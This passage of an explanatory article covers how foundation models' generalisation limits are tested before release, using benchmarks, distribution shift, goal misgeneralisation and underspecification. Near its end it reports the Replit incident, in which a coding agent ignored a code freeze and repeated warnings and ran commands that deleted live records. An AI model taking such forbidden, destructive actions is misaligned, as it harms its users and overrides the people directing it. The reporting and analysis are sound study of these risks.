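# Testing the Limits of Generalisation in Foundation Models Before Deployment

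## Foundation models, decisions and generalisation

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data and then adapted, by its makers or others, to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Because one model has so many uses, people will eventually run it under conditions that its training data did not contain. Researchers call good performance under those conditions generalisation, and every model's ability to generalise has limits. Testing before deployment is an attempt to find those limits. Some foundation models only answer questions, but others move a robot's arm or fill in forms on a website, where a failure can break something.

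The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report written by more than 100 people at Stanford University. Most foundation models learn by self-supervision, which means that the training task is generated automatically from the raw data. For example, the model may have to predict a hidden word in a sentence. Because nobody has to label the data, the training set can grow to the size of the web. After this training, the model can be adapted to a particular task by fine-tuning or prompting. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the task. In prompting, the user describes the task in words and leaves the model unchanged. Someone who pastes a foreign letter into a chatbot and asks for a translation is prompting a foundation model.

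GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made prompting famous. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, recalls that it could translate between languages and answer trivia questions without training specific to either task. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to pick up tasks from a prompt or anticipated that it would. Such unplanned abilities make a model more useful but harder to test. An engineer who builds in an ability on purpose has some idea of its limits, but an ability that emerges from the data comes with no specification. In the abstract of their Stanford report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "we currently lack a clear understanding of how they work, when they fail", where "we" included the whole research field as well as the companies building the models. They were describing the models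 of 2021, but much of the later concern with testing starts from that statement.

### Models that act

A decision-making system chooses actions that change the situation it faces next, whereas a model that translates a letter produces its output and stops. When a thermostat switches the heating on, for example, the room warms up and the thermostat's next reading changes. The rule it follows, which is to switch the heating on below 19 degrees, is its policy.

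Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, give the standard formal version. At each step t the environment is in some state sₜ. The policy π assigns a probability to every available action, the system draws an action aₜ from those probabilities, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities T that depend on both sₜ and aₜ. One run from start to finish is an episode. Leaving rewards aside, and writing μ for the distribution of starting states, the probability of a whole episode is a product:

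μ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The policy determines the action at every step, so two policies that start in the same kitchen can end up in quite different situations. By contrast, two programs that label photographs will receive the same photographs whatever labels they give.

Gato, a DeepMind model presented in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), was the first well-known attempt to use one network as the policy for hundreds of unrelated tasks. The researchers trained it on 604 tasks, converting text, image patches, button presses and robot joint torques into one long sequence of numbered tokens. Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, which was small even then, because it had to run fast enough to control a real robot. To run it, the researchers feed in a prompt, usually part of a recorded demonstration of the task, followed by the first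 observation. The network generates an action one token at a time, the software converts the tokens into a button press or an arm movement, the environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. Gato played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a single set of weights. It reached more than half of an expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks.

Gato's results on tasks outside its training set were mixed. All of the robot data in pretraining showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. To get Gato to stack blue on green, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 new demonstrations, plus some simulated ones, and it succeeded 60% of the time on the real robot. A baseline trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. On an Atari boxing game held out of pretraining, a smaller version of Gato got no benefit from its earlier training, and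 a network starting from random weights seemed to do better. The team suspected that the game looked too different from the pretraining data.

"A Generalist Agent" includes a model card for Gato, a standard fact sheet that covers a model's intended uses. The card lists DeepMind's own researchers as the users and rules out commercial or production use. According to the paper, the tools for limiting harm from such agents "require further research before these agents are deployed". Neither the model nor this caution reflects current practice.

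Robotics went on to adopt a more specialised design, the vision-language-action model, a foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Lee dates its breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language-and-image model that the company had trained to generate robot actions directly. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing for these models, describes how they control a robot. At each control step, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's own reading of its posture. It returns a short run of actions, called a chunk, and the robot's control system works out the joint movements needed to carry them out. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) includes only models that control the robot directly, which excludes those that just pick a ready-made skill from a list. An everyday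 example is a household robot told to tidy the sofa, one of the chores in the data that Xiaomi (2026) collected in real homes for its own robot model.

A software agent runs the same kind of loop inside a computer. It reads the screen or the files, then clicks, types or runs a command, and looks at the result. An example task is dealing with a driving licence on a government website.

As of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can format legal documents and navigate the website of the Texas motor-vehicle department. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it also steered a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in homes they have never entered before. They complete the whole task in 56% of trials, according to the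 company's own count, cited in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

### Testing on held-out data

Machine learning researchers usually rely on benchmarks to decide what they can conclude from a figure like 56%. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) describe a prediction benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a long-popular benchmark, the problem is to identify the digit in a small image of handwriting, and the best methods now get about 99.87% right. The format spread after the American defence research agency DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s, because the agency wanted a way to check progress after paying for years of grand promises about machine intelligence.

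The evaluation portion does the real work. Researchers gather data from one source, train on part of it and keep the rest back. They then average the model's errors over the n examples they held out:

measured error = (1/n) × Σ error on example i

This average is an estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over an unlimited supply of new examples from that source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the measured average. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution. There must also be enough examples for the average to stabilise.

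Developers routinely break the first condition, often without training on any test examples, by trying a model on the test set, adjusting it and trying again. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if a team keeps whichever version has the lowest test error, that error will understate the true one, sometimes substantially. In *Decision 1.0*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models that choose among the outcomes an application allows, for instance in customer service or invoice handling. They report that they looked at much of their benchmark repeatedly during development, so they do not present their scores as results on a fresh blind test. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the inference can still hold when there is some dependence between model and test data, but the error bounds are wider and more data is needed.

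Testers have to run a policy to find out how well it performs. It is easier to measure how well the model predicts the actions in held-out recorded episodes, but this may not show how well it will do when it acts. DeepMind had such figures for Gato and chose not to report them, because they did not correlate well with Gato's scores when it performed tasks outside its training set.

### The test mix and the deployment mix

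The second condition, that all examples come from one distribution, is the one that real use tends to violate. A little notation makes the consequence exact. Let c stand for a condition under which the model may have to work, such as a particular hospital, kitchen or website layout, and let s(c) be the model's probability of success under it. Write P(c) for the share of condition c in the test and Q(c) for its share in use. Expected success is then an average over conditions, taken once with each set of weights:

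S(P) = Σ P(c) × s(c)

S(Q) = Σ Q(c) × s(c)

The model affects both lines only through s(c), which is the same in each. Subtracting gives S(P) − S(Q) = Σ [P(c) − Q(c)] × s(c), so results can differ between test and use even if the model doesn't change.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, supply real numbers for a case with two conditions. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for studying this kind of gap. In one of them a model looks at satellite images and classifies how people use the land. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. Suppose, with invented shares, that the designer's test images come mostly from the Americas and that an aid agency then uses the model mostly in Africa:

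| Region | Success rate s(c) | Share in test P(c) | Share in use Q(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 55.3% | 90% | 20% |
| Africa | 32.8% | 10% | 80% |
| **Expected success** | | **about 53%** | **about 37%** |

The agency's score is nearly 16 percentage points below the published one. The arithmetic is correct, and a larger test set with the same 90:10 split would still have given about 53%.

A distribution shift is a difference between P and Q, or between the training mix and either of them. Koh and colleagues use the term mainly for differences between training and test data, and they distinguish two forms. In a subpopulation shift, as with the satellite images from different regions, every condition appears in training and only the proportions change. In domain generalisation, the conditions are new, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals is used at another.

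New conditions are the harder case for a tester, because when P(c) is zero, s(c) drops out of the formula for S(P) and no amount of testing under P will reveal it. If a fifth of all use falls under conditions absent from the test, S(Q) could lie anywhere in a band 20 points wide, even with perfect measurements of everything else.

Not every shift does harm. If s(c) is the same for every c, the weights make no difference. Koh and colleagues examined several further datasets, including one on object recognition for driving in different places, but left them out of their collection because the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance. Because they selected for such drops, their ten datasets show how large the losses can be but not how often they occur.

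Broad training can help as well. Bommasani and colleagues compare CLIP, a foundation model trained on images together with text, with a standard image classifier. Both scored 76% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, but CLIP was 6% more accurate on a newer set of similar photographs and 35% more accurate on a set of sketches. Testing on ImageNet alone would have missed these differences. They also warn that broad training has limits. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may still fail to recognise a cow elsewhere, and training cannot cover facts that change afterwards.

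A claim of generalisation is only as clear as its account of what was new. Figure's household trials are a good example. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them beforehand. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report of September 2026, the toys, towels and bedding were also absent from the data for the three tasks. Figure had already trained the robots on those tasks (tidying, folding and bed-making) elsewhere. Trials earned no partial credit and failed automatically if a person had to step in for safety. The model succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. This is decent evidence that the pretraining carried over to new rooms and new objects, but it is no evidence about a fourth chore, and the 56% is still an S(P) for rented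 homes in one part of California.

### Designer and deployer

Different people usually determine the two mixes. The designer, who trains and releases the model, decides what goes into P. The deployer determines Q by choosing a particular use for the model. Bommasani and colleagues describe five stages (data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment) and observe that a different organisation could handle each one. Xiaomi, for instance, offers its robot model as a ready-to-use download, so someone unknown to the company may deploy it in a new kitchen.

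A deployer knows the kitchen, the hospital or the customers, but often has little idea what the training data contained. A designer has the data and the test results but cannot list all the future uses, and any defect in the model passes to everyone who builds on it. As a partial remedy, the Stanford report suggested in 2021 that designers measure performance on a representative set of possible uses and commit to documenting the results, much as data sheets document the properties of metals and plastics.

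## What a limit of generalisation is

A model's limit of generalisation is the boundary in the space of conditions beyond which its probability of success falls below a chosen tolerance. Let s(c) again be the probability of success under condition c, and let τ be the tolerance, say 95%. The conditions with s(c) ≥ τ lie within the limit, and the rest lie beyond it.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which only one condition varies. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the network produces a route one turn at a time. To imitate road closures, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, with a fixed probability at each turn, and let it continue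 from there. That probability is the condition c. A route succeeds if every turn follows a real street and it ends at the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

At a tolerance of 95%, the limit of the shortest-route network is between 0% and 1% detours. At a tolerance of 60%, the same network's limit is between 1% and 10%. The wandering network's limit is between 50% and 75% at a tolerance of 95%, and the researchers did not test far enough to find its limit at 60%.

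Real conditions vary in many ways at once, so the boundary is rarely a single number. A robot may cope with either dim light or a high shelf alone, but drop the mug when it faces both.

The limit also depends on what counts as the task. If a deployer required the shortest route, the wandering network would probably fail even with no detours, because it learned from meandering routes. Access to tools also changes the limit. A language model that often makes mistakes in ten-digit multiplication will rarely do so once it can run a calculator program.

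A prompt can also limit how a model generalises. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", then gave the right answer once the user had supplied the 6. Gopher could do the addition, so the limit most likely came from the examples in the prompt.

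### Changes that can expose a limit

Testers look for limits by changing something. Grouping the changes by what they alter is useful because a model may tolerate one kind and not another. The examples here are invented.

| What changes | A kitchen robot | A software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The mug has an unfamiliar pattern | The website has a dark theme |
| Position | The mug is on the far side of the sink | The "submit" button has moved |
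| Wording | "Clear that up" instead of "put the mug away" | "Get me out of this contract" instead of "cancel" |
| Goal | Wash the mug instead of shelving it | Dispute a bill instead of paying it |
| Combination of known parts | A familiar mug inside a familiar pan | Two familiar forms that depend on each other |
| Length | A whole dishwasher instead of one mug | Forty forms instead of one |
| Body or toolset | A gripper with three fingers instead of two | A different browser |
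| The world since training | The owner has had the kitchen refitted | The licensing rules have changed |

Changing one condition in a test can also change another. Shah and colleagues trained a game-playing agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. The agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields were useful. Later in the longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept gathering shields and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. An agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The longer episodes hurt the agent's performance because they led to periods without monsters, which it had hardly ever encountered in training.

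A system that acts can also change its environment. In another of their games, the agent earns its reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer there are. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared the forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. The agent's growing skill had created unfamiliar conditions, even though nobody had changed the test.

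### Failures of other kinds

Before calling a model's failure on a test a limit of generalisation, the tester has to rule out other explanations, including that the model lacks the capability altogether. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training it from scratch. The tuning might involve rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning on a little data. In practice, a tester looks for any favourable condition under which the model succeeds. If nobody can find one, there is no boundary to draw between conditions where the model succeeds and conditions where it fails, although the search may have been too short.

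A failure may also be bad luck, because a model that draws randomly at every step can succeed and then fail under identical conditions. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the wandering taxi network and attributed 6% of its illegal turns to unlucky draws. In those cases, the network had assigned illegal turns a combined probability of less than one in a thousand, but the sampling picked one anyway. Small chances add up over a long task, so at one in a thousand per turn, more than 9% of 99-turn routes would contain an illegal turn. Only repeated runs under the same condition can distinguish a low s(c) from an unlucky draw.

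Vulnerability to attack is different again, because an attacker searches for the condition under which a model does worst. Vafa and colleagues also tested hostile detours, which replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated lowest. With three-quarters of the turns replaced, the wandering network succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 74% under random detours. The shortest-route network failed about as often under random detours as under hostile ones. With 1% of turns replaced, it succeeded 69% of the time under random detours and 66% under hostile ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Success against a determined attacker is close to the minimum of s(c) over all the conditions the attacker can create, so a model with a high limit for ordinary changes may still be easy to attack.

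### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent may also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal. The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a large variety of levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

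During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more randomness made it rarer still.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation has two parts. The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its path must be more probable on the assumption that it is maximising some reward than on the assumption that it is following an aimless routine:

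p(path | pursues some reward) > p(path | aimless routine)

Each side is an average over many candidate rewards or routines. The second part excludes agents that merely break down. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner round the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. Its final score was far below zero, which is about what a stuck agent usually scores.

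Both papers use "goal" to describe behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. Whether a behaviour counts as a failure also depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure if the designer wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, but its training was consistent with both goals.

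The CoinRun agent is beyond its limit, as defined above, if success means collecting the coin. A tester who recorded only whether it survived to the end of the level would have found no limit. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, describes an agent that did pursue the coin after it continued learning on the altered levels without reward information. That could help a deployer who can collect samples of the new conditions, but a designer cannot collect samples of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

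### Underspecification

The original CoinRun levels left open which of two policies the agent would learn. This is an example of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting weights), then determine which model it returns.

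Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people I grows as

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose one forecaster chooses β = 0.5 and D = 5, and another chooses β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs give growth of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first forecast peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, some forecasts with the same early fit had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

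Large networks have the same problem. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The correlations between a copy's ordinary score and its scores on damaged pictures were indistinguishable from zero. A larger classifier with much more pretraining did better on both tests, but its copies' scores also varied more on damaged pictures than on ordinary ones.

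The researchers repeated the exercise with ten versions of a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The versions were trained identically but had different defects, which suggests that a mismatch between training and use was not the only cause.

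A model's held-out score therefore does not show where its limit lies, and a retrained copy may have a different limit. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for whatever the application requires. A tester can break scores down by subgroup, measure them on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not.

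### The taxi routes

The taxi networks scored well on the usual measures. Vafa and colleagues built the training data by joining real pick-up and drop-off points with routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training sets ranged from 2.9 million shortest routes to 91 million random ones. No pair of start and destination appeared in both training and test. On the unseen pairs, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Almost every turn the networks ranked first was legal.

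However, legal moves are weak evidence. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without seeing the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore devised a harder test. If two different routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, a network should allow exactly the same continuations after both. The wandering network scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and the shortest-route network scored 0.10. The researchers also drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the networks had no coherent map of Manhattan and that this made them fragile when they had to take detours.

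Beckmann and colleagues dispute this diagnosis for the wandering network. They could identify the current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to encode a different intersection, the next turn usually changed to match. So the network does have a good map and uses it, but it loses track of its position. Its training journeys started a median of 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the map-drawing test. Positions at least 60 moves into a journey and still at least 20 from the end made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of that test. In such positions, the internal signal for the current intersection weakens and the network confuses one intersection with another. Forced detours also lead it into such positions.

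As a check, the team reinforced the correct position after every move. The success rate with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing its place therefore accounts for some of the network's failures, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed. The original conclusion also looks right for the shortest-route network, where the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections.

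The measured limits hold whichever explanation is correct, but the remedies differ. The wandering network might need more practice on long journeys, while the shortest-route network needs different data. Other researchers have since used the taxi data as a benchmark for training methods meant to produce more coherent maps, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

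### The planetary orbits

Kepler could predict a planet's path because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = G × m₁m₂/r², which also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict planets' paths also learns Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on held-out systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error). The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and had it predict the rest, which it did badly.

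In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, the team used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity that the network's answers implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. As a control, the team gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a model that had the right quantities.

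Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate words, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The Stanford team instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. A network given the last 100 positions then encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while one given only the last two encoded the force almost perfectly.

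The network with the longer context, which had learned Kepler's ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately, so a designer choosing between the two by test score would have kept it. The team suspects that the force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training, but did not test this.

Pretraining can help a network with a new task even if the network hasn't learned the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues pretrained a transformer on the board game Othello and found that it did not extrapolate from the state of the board as it should. After fine-tuning, it still judged which colour held more of the board with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an identical network without pretraining.

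All of these networks were small by current standards and learned from a single kind of data. The 2025 paper also includes a brief trial of three general-purpose models of the time (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). The researchers gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. Because the trial used only five solar systems and left the forces unlabelled, it is weak evidence about those models and no evidence about their successors. The poor estimates are still puzzling, because the researchers had told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, and Newton's law must have appeared in their training data many times.

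### Deciding what is new

The taxi and orbit researchers knew exactly what their networks had trained on, but "new" was still ambiguous. Every pair of start and destination in the taxi tests was new in that it was absent from the training data. Some pairs were also much further apart than the training pairs, and this distance caused most of the network's difficulty.

When a model is trained on much of the internet, outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and even the designer can hardly check all of it. The data may contain a test problem word for word, in translation or with different numbers. Or it may lack the problem but include a forum post explaining how to solve it. The model may give the same correct answer in each case, so a tester who sees only the answer cannot tell recall from generalisation.

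Researchers can try to avoid this problem by inventing tasks that are unlikely to be on the web. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a series of simulated rooms containing balls. The first room has ordinary physics, and each of the next fourteen changes one physical law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places a model in an invented universe, lets it run experiments and asks it to state the laws. In one such universe, gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, and a constant force also pushes everything north. With 16 rounds of experiments there, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the altered gravity but missed the push. The grader gave its explanation 4 out of 10.

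The altered gravity is a standard result for a two-dimensional world, and the agent derived it from Gauss's law, a law commonly taught in physics courses. The invented universe was thus partly familiar, and the agent got only the familiar part right. A single run proves little, but this one illustrates why "new" is too coarse a label for a whole task. A tester can be more exact by listing which parts of the task are probably absent from the training data and explaining why they think so.

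## The argument for finding the limits before release

A good test score can leave a model's limits unknown, and if nobody looks for them before release, users will find them afterwards. The argument that the designer should look first has five premises:

1. Success under familiar conditions does not establish success under unfamiliar ones.
2. Users will bring unfamiliar conditions.
3. Failures by systems that act can be costly, irreversible and shared by every product built on the same model.
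4. The designer is best placed to look, because it has the training data, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the power to withhold release.
5. Finding a limit in a test usually costs less than finding it in use.

The conclusion is that the designer should search for serious limits before releasing the model. People have objected to every premise. They have also objected to the conclusion, arguing that a passed test can make users careless.

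### Whether better models will remove the problem

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, illustrates the first premise. It used a web browser by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. According to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, its model completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, but only 38.1% in OSWorld, which also covers desktop programs. OSWorld may simply be harder, so the gap doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's account of its pre-release tests, describes a more specific failure that Operator's skill at navigating would not have predicted. Testers asked it to find a virus's genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but got the letters wrong every time, because it misread or miscounted them on the screen.

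Broad training helps models generalise further, as CLIP's results on sketches showed. One might expect limits like Operator's to disappear as models improve, since Operator is an old system. On this view, designers should spend their money on training rather than on mapping defects that the next version won't have.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, measuring, for example, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it copes with a reworded instruction. Newer models may have closed the gap, but someone would have to test them to find out. People also give more capable models longer tasks and less supervision, so they still reach the limits of better models. OpenAI's *Safety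 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a model which can work for long periods has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss them.

### Whether anyone can foresee the conditions

The second premise is hard to deny. Geoffrey Fowler wrote in the Washington Post about a week he spent trying out Operator in early 2025. He had it book a restaurant, make a meme, change a Facebook privacy setting and try to negotiate with a customer service agent. He also asked it to find a cheaper internet plan. His provider's website listed one at "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was paying. Operator missed the minus sign and reported a plan for $13 a month.

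But if users' conditions are so varied, the designer can't list them in advance and may learn more from a gradual release than from any test. OpenAI makes this case in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so it treated early systems with outsized caution. It initially withheld GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI therefore releases systems step by step, studies how people use them and improves the safeguards, a policy it calls iterative deployment. It argues that this also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

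OpenAI is right that real use reveals failures that tests miss, but gradual release works best when failures are easy to notice, easy to fix and common enough to turn up among the first users. The designer must also be able to withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Before the first stage, the designer needs test results to decide who gets access and which tasks to block. OpenAI's 2026 article on long-running models calls pre-deployment evaluations "essential".

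Designers can also predict much of a model's future use from past use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and has the new model write another. The company uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will give them after release. In a study that drew on about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so a service handling 100 million messages a day could see up to 500 cases a day of a failure the method can't measure. Past conversations may also differ from what people will ask of a more capable model.

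Developers of industrial agents also learn about limits early. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on such agents. Only 9.1% offered evidence oriented towards deployment, yet a lack of generalisation was among the most widely reported limitations. The review covers only what researchers chose to report, so it can't show how many limits they missed. Still, developers can find many limits before release, so it makes little sense to leave them all for users to discover.

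### Costly and shared failures

A person can ignore a bad answer, but an AI agent's action may take effect before anyone has seen it. OpenAI ran its Operator agent without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected users to set. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

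The harm can also spread, because products built on the same model may share its defects. Bommasani and colleagues call this reliance on a few models homogenisation, and warn that it creates single points of failure. Suppose 100 companies each use an agent that has a 1% chance of failing on a certain date format. If the agents fail independently, one failure is expected, and 50 at once are practically impossible. If they all run on one model that has a 1% chance of containing the defect, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. The companies might then be unable to help one another, and their customers would have no other company to turn to.

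A similar problem can arise when organisations share a method for judging people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker, but its correlated failures can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Buying models from different makers may not solve the problem either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

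*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that models may agree simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy, so both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the hard ones right, independently of the other. They then agree on 100% of the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, without sharing any defect.

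The argument that products will fail in the same way is stronger when they run on the same model, because the common cause is known. Even then, a defect in the model may not reach every product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of how companies evaluate foundation models, points out that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unpredictably.

Two widely reported incidents from 2025 bear on whether the failures so far have been minor, as a sceptic who accepts all this could still argue.

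### The deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. SaaStr published its own account of what happened over those nine days:

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. It kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.
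2. The agent ran some database queries that returned no results.
3. It then ran destructive commands, which deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr had assumed that the agent was working on a separate development database, but Replit used a single database for development and live data.
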